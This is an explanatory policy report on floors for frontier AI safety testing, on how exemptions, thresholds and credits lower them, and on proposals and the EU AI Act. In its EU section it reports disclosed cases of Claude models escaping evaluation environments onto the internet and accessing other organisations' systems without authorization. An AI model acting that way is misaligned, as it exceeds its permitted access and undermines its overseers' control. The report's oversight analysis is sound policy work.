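# International Minimum Commitments to AI Safety Testing, and How Exemptions Weaken Them

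## What a minimum commitment is and how an exemption lowers it

A minimum commitment, or floor, is the least that every party to an agreement must do. In AI policy, it applies to safety testing by frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Safety testing means evaluating a model for dangerous capabilities, misuse and loss of control, before or during its use. A tester might check whether a model gives a novice effective help with a pathogen, can break into a computer network, or evades human supervision.

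No binding international minimum for AI safety testing exists. The closest recent text is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026. The declaration is voluntary, which experts criticized in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* (2026). The governments of the United States and China had not signed it, nor had Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). A binding minimum would need a level (how much each party must do) and a scope (who must do it, and for which activities). Exemptions narrow the scope, so developers can do much less even when the level in the text stays the same.

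### Why developers and states may each do too little

Testing takes a developer money and time, and the lost time often hurts more. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gave an early account of the problem from inside OpenAI. In most industries, three forces push companies to make safe products: customers who prefer them, courts that award damages, and regulators. Askell and colleagues judged all three weaker in AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model for safety, so they cannot pay more for the safer one. Some of the harm also falls on people who bought nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images made of someone without their consent, which harm the victim but do not cost the company money.

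Safety is therefore partly a public good, which Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues define in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* as a good that is available to all and that one party can use without leaving less for others. Each company pays for its own precautions but everyone shares the benefit, so each can hope to rely on the others' precautions. According to Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when three equal companies race and a catastrophe would ruin them all, each weighs only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The prize for finishing first also encourages speed. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, dean of the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy and co-author of a model of this race, argues in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026) that companies may support common rules out of self-interest,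 because such rules ease the pressure to keep pace with rivals. This is the advantage of a common minimum over a company's private promise.

Governments face a similar choice. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala warns that a developer that finds one country's safety audits too burdensome may move its work to a country with laxer rules. The stricter country would then lose the industry while still being exposed to the risk.

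None of this makes under-provision certain. Askell and colleagues conceded that late entrants to a market often do better than pioneers, in which case firms have less to gain by neglecting safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two profit-seeking firms and found that both can pause without government intervention when they are level with each other, provided that their capabilities are not too far ahead of safety. Past that point they race. Blomquist and colleagues raise the possibility that a very powerful state might gain enough from safety to pay for it alone. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little behavioural evidence on the other side. Players who had fallen behind leaned more towards the unsafe option, and players responded to what their opponent had just done. The experiment used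 a simple game, however, so its results may not apply to companies.

### Floors on spending, practice and outcome

A spending floor requires each developer to give a minimum share of its budget or computing power to safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites two non-binding precedents: OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, and a proposal by Bengio and colleagues that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use. A practice floor requires developers to take particular steps, such as running a given set of tests before release. An outcome floor requires them to keep risk below a stated level by any means they choose.

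Scholars of regulation have long made a similar distinction. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, by Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, uses cars as an example. A government can require a specific type of catalytic converter, or it can limit emissions and let the manufacturer decide how to meet the limit. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese calls the first approach regulating means and the second regulating ends. Spending and practice floors regulate means, while an outcome floor regulates ends. A principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", an example from *From Principles to Rules* (2024), also regulates ends, but far more loosely.

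An auditor can check a firm's spending from its accounts, but spending is weak evidence of safety. The main concern is risk, and nobody yet knows how to measure the chance that a model escapes control. When goals are this hard to measure and firms differ greatly, regulators sometimes require each firm to assess its own hazards and plan against them, an approach that The Regulatory Review's *Types of Regulation* (2016) calls management-based. This sets a minimum for the firm's safety practices, but the firm largely decides what that minimum contains.

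It also matters who owes the duty. A treaty binds states, and each state must then pass a law that binds its companies, so exemptions can enter at both stages. Negotiators might leave out military systems, and a national legislature might then leave out small firms. A developer owes only the duties left after both exemptions. A pledge by companies needs no legislation but covers only those that sign. The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 committed to safety controls and audits, but the accord sets no penalties, according to Gan's paper on racing. In separate passages of the Paris Declaration, policy makers recognise that legal frameworks need to settle who is accountable for large-scale damage, and developers commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". That phrase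 leaves each company room to decide when the commitment applies.

### Six ways to owe less

| Term | What it does | An example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Releases a whole party, product or use from the duty | A testing law does not apply to models that a developer builds only for armed forces |
| Carve-out | Removes part of a covered party's activity from the base on which the duty is calculated | A developer owes a fifth of its research budget to safety but leaves defence contracts out of that budget |
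| Credit | Counts something other than the required act towards the duty | A developer enters the wages of the staff who guard its data centres as safety research |
| Deferral | Gives some parties or products a later start date | Start-ups begin testing two years after large companies |
| Equivalence clause | Accepts compliance with another regime, or likeness to an approved product, in place of the duty | A developer skips tests on a new model because it closely resembles one that passed |
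| Threshold | Sets the size, computing power or revenue above which the duty applies | Only models that took more than a set number of computing operations to train need testing |

Such provisions are common in law. *Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021) studies the waivers, exemptions and exceptions by which regulators lift or limit a duty. In US federal law, it counts about one word that relieves someone of an obligation for every five or six that impose one. Relief can spare firms pointless burdens and save a regulator's resources for cases that matter, so *Unrules* does not treat it as a defect in itself. Its concern is that the more freely regulators can grant relief, the more room business has to influence the law.

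Thresholds are the exemptions easiest to defend as harmless. Training a leading model costs millions of dollars, so a threshold on computing power, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, can cover the models most likely to be dangerous while exempting universities and small companies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends thresholds for this reason, as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, but also describes how models can escape them. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run of a model's main training, whereas the European rule also counts later work such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised set of data. The same model can therefore be above the threshold in one country and below it in another, even when both laws set the same number. The article also cites estimates that better algorithms have the same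 effect as doubling computing power about every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a given model after 27 months with an eighth of the computing power. A threshold that is not updated will therefore exempt increasingly capable models from the duty, even though no legislature voted to exempt them.

### The effective floor

For a spending floor it is possible to put the damage into one figure. Let r be the nominal rate, meaning the share of research that the rule requires developers to devote to safety. Developer i has a research budget Bᵢ, of which the rule covers a share cᵢ. Some of what the developer counts towards its duty may be work that it would have done anyway. Such work lacks additionality, and kᵢ is the amount of it. The effective floor is then

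E = Σ(r × cᵢ × Bᵢ − kᵢ) / ΣBᵢ

The numerator is the total new safety work that results from the rule, and the denominator is all research, whether or not the rule covers it. A developer cannot use credits beyond what it owes, so kᵢ never exceeds r × cᵢ × Bᵢ.

In a hypothetical example of the formula, three developers, A, B and C, each have a research budget of 100, and the floor is 20%. A complies in full and would have spent nothing on safety without the rule. B counts 8 units that it would have spent anyway. A defence exemption covers half of C's work.

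| Developer | Budget | Share covered | Owed | Credits that are not additional | New safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 100 | 100% | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| C | 100 | 50% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 300 | | 50 | 8 | 42 |

The effective floor is 42/300, or 14%. The missing six percentage points are a loss on paper, because they follow from the wording of the rule and from how the developers already worked, before anyone reacts to it. If C responds by moving work into its defence division, or simply by relabelling it, until the rule covers only 20% of its budget, then C owes 4, the total falls to 36, and the effective floor falls to 12%. Those two further points are a loss through changed behaviour. The text of the rule is the same, and no one could have calculated this loss from it in advance.

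Neither loss would appear in compliance statistics. Before C moves its work, the covered budgets total 250 units and the developers report spending 50 on safety. Afterwards the figures are 220 and 44. Safety spending is 20% of the covered budgets in both years, so an inspector could truthfully certify full compliance each time.

The same formula covers the other devices. An exemption, or a threshold that a developer stays under, sets cᵢ to zero. A deferral sets it to zero for a time, so a two-year delay in a five-year agreement removes 40% of a developer's duty if the developer's budget stays level. An equivalence clause lowers cᵢ only if the other regime demands less, and then by the difference. The effect of an exemption depends heavily on the size of the exempt developer's budget. Ten exempt start-ups with budgets of 1 each would lower the 14% only to about 13.5%.

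An exemption can also raise the formula's result. If C would have refused to join without the defence exemption, the agreement should be compared with one that binds only A and B, which yields 32/300, or 10.7%. The agreement with the exemption yields more, 12%, even after C has moved its work. The case for the exemption therefore depends largely on whether C really would have stayed out, and C has an incentive to say it would whether or not that is true.

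Two of the inputs, the base and kᵢ, are harder to determine than they appear in the example. In the illustrative split in Gan's paper on allocation, a company devotes 50% of its computing power to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. A 20% floor would require 20 units in every 100 if it applied to all of the company's computing power, but 11 if it applied only to the 55 units used for research. Since the company already devotes 5 units to safety, it would have to add 15 in the first case and 6 in the second. kᵢ depends on what a developer would have done without the rule, which no auditor can observe. It is also not always clear what counts as safety work. Gan points out that legitimate safety research can also advance capability, which would let a developer claim credit for work it wanted to do for commercial reasons.

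### Where a single number fails

E measures effort, and more effort need not mean more safety. A developer that must spend more on safety may feel free to move faster, which is known as offsetting behaviour, and the formula does not account for this. An average also doesn't show the worst case. Suppose an outcome floor limits each of three developers to a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and their risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then about 3%. If one developer is exempted and its risk rises to 10%, the total chance rises to about 12%, roughly four times as high, even though the other two developers still meet the standard.

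A practice floor has no counterpart to E, because tests have no common unit. If a rule lists ten tests and a developer is exempt from one, the loss can't be expressed as 10% of the floor. A model can do well on nine tests of fraud and hacking and still be able to help someone culture a pathogen. Tests also differ in how hard the tester tries, whether the tester works for the developer, and which version of the model is tested. Much depends on what must happen after a bad result. An exemption from the duty to delay a release would leave all ten tests in place but remove most of the reason to run them. Describing the loss therefore means stating which models are exempt, from which tests, and with what consequences.

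Several kinds of evidence help show how large these losses would be. The texts of laws, pledges and proposals establish the nominal level and much of the loss on paper. Developers' records show how they have treated unenforceable promises, though not what they would have done without those promises. There is no record of behaviour under a binding AI rule, so the evidence must come from formal models, whose results depend on the modeller's assumptions, or from older minimum rules in fields such as taxation, defence spending and car emissions. Those rules have existed long enough for researchers to measure the effects of exemptions and credits, but they mostly govern things with an agreed unit, such as money or grams of carbon dioxide, so they are a better guide to spending floors than to testing. Treaty histories help in judging C's threat to stay away, since they record which countries joined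 after getting an exception and how they then used it.

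## Proposals for an international minimum, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers, companies and politicians have proposed many versions of a minimum for AI safety. Some are treaty outlines, and others are proposals for one country's law that their proponents hope to extend abroad. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the treaty proposals. It gives reasons for wanting more than national laws, including competition between states, harm that crosses borders, and the practical problem that one country can verify little alone because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

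### What the spending floors require

In October 2023 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with more than twenty colleagues, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The target was voluntary, with no auditor or penalty to enforce it. "Ethical use" could include work on privacy or biased output, which many companies already fund, so a company might get part of the way to a third by counting its existing staff.

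The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a far more specific proposal in August 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* is a plan for US law that the group would like to extend to other countries, though it calls the ideas tentative and worked them out in about a week. Each frontier company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, either its own or that of outside non-profits. At most 5% could go towards making models more capable. The customer requirement is meant to slow development, because computing power used to serve customers is not being used to train new models, though the company still earns money from it.

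A third sounds like more than 25%, but the AI Futures floor is much the heavier of the two, because its base is all of a company's computing power and not only its research. The difference is easy to see with Gan's illustrative company, if both rules apply to computing power:

| Share of computing power | Customers | Safety research | Making models more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rule | 45% | 5% | 50% |
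| One third of research goes to safety | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| AI Futures floors | 70% | 25% | 5% |

### Telling safety research from capability research

Both floors depend on someone deciding what counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project thinks a regulator would find this very difficult, because companies know far more about their own work and most research will probably advance both safety and capabilities. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it less likely to help with a weapon and also makes it a better product. A method for finding out why a model gives a wrong answer might expose deception, or just help engineers fix the fault and sell more. The researcher's intention doesn't determine whether the work counts as safety research, since a company can use the result for a purpose the researcher never considered.

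A loose definition of safety research lets a company count commercial work, while a strict one can exclude useful research, such as experiments that require training a large model to study how it goes wrong. A mistake matters more when the rule leaves less for capability work. Suppose the company in the table passes off 5 percentage points of capability work as safety research. Under the one-third rule, its real capability work rises from 37% to 42%, an increase of about a seventh. Under the AI Futures floors, it doubles from 5% to 10%. Genuine safety research can have the same effect. When the group estimated the effects of its floors, it assumed that safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% of computing power would.

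The group proposes requiring companies to publish the work, so that auditors rarely need to classify it. A company that spent its safety allocation on capability research would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do this. Auditors would mainly check that the code and results were public.

A company will not want to run safety experiments on its best production code if it must then publish that code, so its researchers might study systems unlike the ones in use. The group would therefore allow some exceptions, for instance for code that reveals a model's architecture, and would let researchers ask the auditors for more. The auditors would still have to make sure that companies published any progress in capability. That partly brings back the original problem, because auditors must judge whether each redaction hides a capability result,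 and more exceptions mean more of these judgements. The group would start with a floor of about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capability work, and raise it only once the arrangement was producing real safety research.

The customer floor has gaps too. A company could supply an outside firm with computing power, have that firm generate training data, and take the data back. To prevent this, the group would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and would put auditors inside each company to check. The group suggests a customer floor of 100% as a stopgap pause, but companies could still stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. A fixed percentage also gains most of its extra time while models are relatively weak. The group thinks that time is worth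 more later, when the risk is greater and AI systems can help with safety work.

Checks between countries would have to be stronger than checks within one, because auditors acceptable to several governments would be harder to find and a state has more ways to tamper with equipment than a company has. The group therefore wants monitoring devices built into the hardware. It also worries about "dark compute", meaning unmonitored computing power outside the agreement. Dark compute has the same effect as an exemption, because its owner can skip the safety work when inspectors do not know the computing power exists.

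The group would ideally like an outcome floor, under which outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work and the government would set a limit, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. If three companies stayed at that limit and their risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe within a year would be about 30%. The group concedes that 1% is enormously high by aviation standards and that companies might struggle to achieve even that. It also warns that such estimates rest on judgement, so companies can pressure the assessors and a hostile government can use the assessments against a company it dislikes. A required share of computing power is harder to manipulate in these ways.

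Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposes subsidizing safety research instead of requiring it, through a 25% tax credit on whatever a company spends above the previous year's amount. A company that goes from 100 to 120 would receive 5. A 25% credit on the full 120 would cost the government 30, mostly for work the company was already doing. Crediting only the increase is a rough way to exclude work that companies would have done anyway, which neither of the spending floors does. But a company that would have expanded its safety team without the credit still receives it for that growth. If the comparison is always with the previous year alone, a company that alternates between 80 and 120 receives 10 every second year, while one that spends a steady 100 receives nothing. The credit also sets no minimum, because companies can ignore it without penalty. Officials would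 still have to decide what counts as safety research.

### Certifying countries

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose oversight of AI meets an agreed minimum standard, and leave companies to national regulators. Trade restrictions would put pressure on countries to comply. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to them. Trager and colleagues suggested that a country might have to apply both restrictions to earn its own certificate. They based the proposal partly on the international bodies for civil aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering.

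The trade conditions address the problem Marwala describes, in which a developer escapes strict audits by moving abroad. A developer that moved to an uncertified country would lose its customers in the certified ones and might lose its supply of chips. Staying out is expensive for a country if the largest markets and the countries that make advanced chips join. Otherwise, a small country may lose more trade by joining than it gains. The import ban would also be hard to apply to physical goods, because a customs officer cannot tell from a machine part whether an uncertified model helped to design it. The rule would have to rely on suppliers' declarations.

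The plan covers only civilian AI. Exempting military AI probably makes it easier to recruit members, because governments that would never open their armed forces to inspection may accept it for their companies. But the same model can serve both military and civilian purposes. A company could train a model under a defence contract and later adapt it for ordinary customers. The standard might then apply to the finished product but not to the training that made it dangerous.

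### Treaties with a computing threshold

Most treaty proposals identify the models they cover by training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Scholefield and colleagues found that these proposals generally set lower thresholds than national rules do. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ for models with "systemic risk", and a 2023 US executive order used 10²⁶ for its reporting duty. The highest of these figures is 100,000 times the lowest. OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so two of the four treaty thresholds would cover it even though it is now far behind the frontier. A threshold that low exempts few dangerous models, but inspectors would have to spend time on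 many harmless ones. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, while other researchers think it needs revising every couple of months.

Several proposals go further and reserve the most powerful models for a joint international laboratory. Bilge would give a Joint AI Safety Laboratory the sole right to build models above 10²³ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would give the same right above 10²⁴ FLOP to a Multinational AGI Consortium (artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most of what people can do). Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues base the threshold on level of risk instead of FLOP. Some of these plans also set a limit that nobody may exceed, which Bilge puts at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

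The laboratory would be exempt from a ban that binds everyone else. The argument in favour is that countries would get a share of the results in return for giving up frontier development at home. With only one laboratory, there would also be no race, and safety researchers could study very capable models under shared supervision. Bilge proposes that the laboratory work on safety as well as build models.

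Scholefield and colleagues reject this exemption and propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that also covers military models. Developers above a computing threshold would undergo audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The case against exempting the laboratory is that ownership by several governments does not make a model safer. The laboratory would hold the most capable models in the world, so a theft or a loss of control there could do the most harm, and its owners would be supervising themselves.

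Separating the ban from the testing duty resolves part of this disagreement. States could allow a joint laboratory to build systems that others may not, and still send in the same auditors. The exemption is much harder to defend if it also covers testing. Military models are a harder problem. Including them would close what may be the largest gap, but if that kept the United States or China out, the treaty could cover less than a civilian one that both had joined.

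All these treaties need tests good enough to justify stopping a developer. Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science. Rewording a prompt can change a result considerably, and the UK's AI Security Institute has stated that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails at a dangerous task is probably safe in that respect, but one that succeeds is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is easier than helping a novice make a weapon. A treaty therefore has to specify who bears the burden of proof. An unclear result lets the developer go ahead if inspectors must show that the model is dangerous, but stops the project if the developer must show that it is safe, as Miotti and Wasil want. Two treaties with identical tests and no exemptions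 could therefore differ greatly in strength.

### Proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to ask mainly for transparency laws. In June 2026 it proposed mandatory tests by qualified third parties for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, with a government agency able to block or withdraw a model. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the duties would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and that also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The financial condition exempts companies below both amounts, however capable their models are, including a start-up that found a cheap way to train a frontier model. Anthropic argues that its thresholds identify the models that could cause a catastrophe.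 It proposes reviewing the thresholds at least once a year and eventually replacing computing power with a measure of capability.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on risk can keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out an early outline of five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit them to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators access like an employee's. They would also have to wait before using a new model to develop its successor. The last principle would tie the pace of development to progress in safeguards. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) that government agencies or licensed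 third parties would carry out the tests, and that the authorities could block training or use when a model's abilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as public release. This would close a gap, because a duty that begins at release exempts any model a company keeps for itself, including one that helps build the next generation. Amodei also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that US states can demand more. A company that complied could still be sued for harm it caused through carelessness. Without that condition, the law could work like an equivalence clause, with a passed test accepted in place of reasonable care.

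A waiting period is hard to impose without an exemption for safety research. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days by law, the AI Futures Project had suggested about nine months, and Anthropic has begun with 14 days. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic's rule applies to research aimed at making future models more capable. The news site Freedom Bunker reports in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that safety work is exempt. The exemption makes sense because the newest model may also be the most useful one for safety research. But it requires Anthropic to distinguish safety research from capability research, which the AI Futures Project expects regulators to find very difficult. The group would like to exempt safety research from its own nine-month rule, but would drop the exemption if companies could exploit it too easily.

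The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but doubts they would have much effect. The major developers already test their models before release, often with outside testers, so a duty to test would by itself add little for them. He also thinks a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much. These doubts suggest that the power to block a model matters more than the duty to test it. Some politicians want to go further than that power. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do it.

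On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes the essay's two principles. The limit would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The same standards would apply to every laboratory but allow for different technical approaches.

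The main difference from Amodei's plan is that OpenAI relies on an agreement among laboratories and gives governments no specific role. As Diario TI points out, the essay also leaves open where the first limit would be, who would verify it and what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. OpenAI proposes to measure capability by combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text, with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If the limit relied mainly on perplexity, a developer could keep improving its models through such techniques without approaching the limit.

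### The cartel objection

Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded testing body. Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, alleges that such plans form a cartel. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the start-up Argil, made a related complaint about Amodei's essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else.

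The worry is reasonable. Much of the cost of testing doesn't depend on a company's size, so it burdens small companies more. Companies that help design the tests can favour their own methods. And if competitors agree to slow down together, customers may get worse products or higher prices, which is why such agreements face scrutiny under competition law. Bueno de Mesquita thinks companies could support common rules out of self-interest, so the rules they support need close examination.

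One reply is that thresholds spare newcomers. Under Anthropic's June framework, a company has no obligations until its revenue or research spending is large. This addresses the cost for small companies but not the influence of large ones, and it reduces safety because the exemption applies even if a small company's model is dangerous. A better reply is to separate payment from control. Drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration for reviewing their products, but the agency makes the decision. An industry-funded testing body could work the same way if governments set the fees and appointed its leaders. By this standard, the charge applies more strongly to OpenAI's agreement among laboratories than to Amodei's proposal for public agencies and licensed testers. But Le Pogam also distrusts the regulator, and complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who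 could block a model. Independent testers do not address that complaint, though courts and published reasons for each decision might.

### Steps by governments

On 21 September 2026, leaders called for mandatory testing and raised the possibility of a UN institution. The G20, a group of large economies, may offer another route. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree a compact on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the four safeguards he has in mind: people would stay in control of AI systems, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would assess how well companies manage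 those risks, and the public would share in the benefits.

So far the proposal is only an outline and does not specify the level or scope of the minimum. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft technical standards for discussion, which may give more detail on the level. The leaders' summit is not until late November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. G20 agreements are not legally binding, so any duty on developers would depend on national legislation.

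Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. As a first step, the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline helps after something has gone wrong, but it does not oblige anyone to run a test beforehand. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He hopes the controls will preserve the American lead and so give US companies room to be careful. Under Trager's plan, a country subject to export controls could regain access to chips by meeting the safety standard, so China would have more reason to accept tests than under Amodei's approach.

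### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it requires | Who owes it | Who checks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023 | A third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | Large technology companies and public funders | No auditor | Smaller companies |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Frontier companies, first in the United States | Auditors inside each company | Some code, from the duty to publish |
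| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Nothing; it offers a 25% tax credit for extra safety spending | No one | Tax officials | Spending up to the previous year's level |
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | National oversight that meets a common standard, backed by import and export bans | States | An International AI Organization | Military AI |
| Joint-laboratory plans, such as Bilge's | No development by others above a threshold | All other developers | Varies | The joint laboratory, from the ban |
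| Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Audits of models, security and governance, with a possible pause | Developers above a computing threshold, including military ones | A network of AI safety institutes | Models below the threshold |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Third-party tests, risk reports and incident reports | Developers above a computing threshold and a financial one | Independent evaluators and a government agency | Capable models from companies with low revenue and research spending |
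| Amodei, November 2026 | Risk assessments, tests, embedded evaluators, a waiting period and limits on pace | Frontier companies under US law | Government agencies or licensed third parties | Developers outside US law |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Safeguards before each new level of capability | Frontier laboratories, by agreement | Left open | Progress that the chosen measures miss |
| Burnham's G20 compact, planned for 2027 | Human control, disclosure, independent assessment and public benefit | G20 members and, through them, developers | Independent experts | Still to be negotiated |

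## Exemptions in the AI laws and pledges now in force

The European Union directly requires some developers to test their models. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws, and those in California and New York rely mainly on companies publishing a safety plan and following it. Companies have also made pledges in Seoul, Washington and Paris, but there is no penalty for breaking them. Most of these laws and pledges have gaps, which matter most where they could exempt one of the few companies that build the most capable models.

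### The European Union's AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them. The rules apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, including American and Chinese companies.

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with "systemic risk" to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks the model could pose across the EU, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. A developer that breaches these duties can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

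Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can contest this by arguing that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it. Officials can therefore correct the threshold's mistakes in individual cases, which they could not do with a fixed number. A leading developer would struggle to win an exception because it would have to argue that its model is less capable than it advertises.

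Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company might use an unreleased model internally for months as a programmer or research assistant, and it is not clear when this stops being research. The Act's preamble suggests that purely internal use may not count as putting a model on the market, but adds that the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk. Judges can use the preamble to interpret the Act, but it creates no duties of its own, so the question remains open.

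The gap matters because models can do harm before any customer uses them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of evaluation environments onto the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents during testing.

The Act also excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the use must be exclusive, a company that sells the same model to the public and to a defence ministry must still test it. But a version built only for the ministry can be exempt, even if the company adds dangerous abilities to it. This exclusion refers to AI systems, whereas the one for research refers to both systems and models, so a lawyer could argue that the general-purpose model inside a military system still falls under the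 Act. In practice, though, the Commission would have little chance of examining a model that never reaches the civilian market.

Open-source developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, under a free licence. The Act exempts them from most of the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and business customers. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so an open model above the threshold needs the same tests as a closed one.

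A larger gap appears after release. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. The person who makes an open model dangerous may therefore not have to test it, and the original developer tested a version that behaved differently.

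Finally, models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers replace their best models within months, so the deferral mostly covers models that few people would now call frontier. It would help developers more if they could present a greatly improved version as the same model.

### The Code of Practice and outside evaluation

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies have the same legal duty but must show compliance another way.

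When the duties began in August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole Code. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, but that chapter contains all the testing commitments. Meta had refused to sign, and no Chinese developer had signed. Refusing to sign doesn't exempt a company from the law, but it gives the company more room to argue about which tests the law requires.

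The Code normally requires qualified outsiders, as well as the developer, to evaluate a model. It makes an exception, a form of equivalence clause, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer compares the models separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for the exception on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks. The reference model must have passed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must foresee no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on quick benchmark tests, and the developer must have no other reason to think it is riskier.

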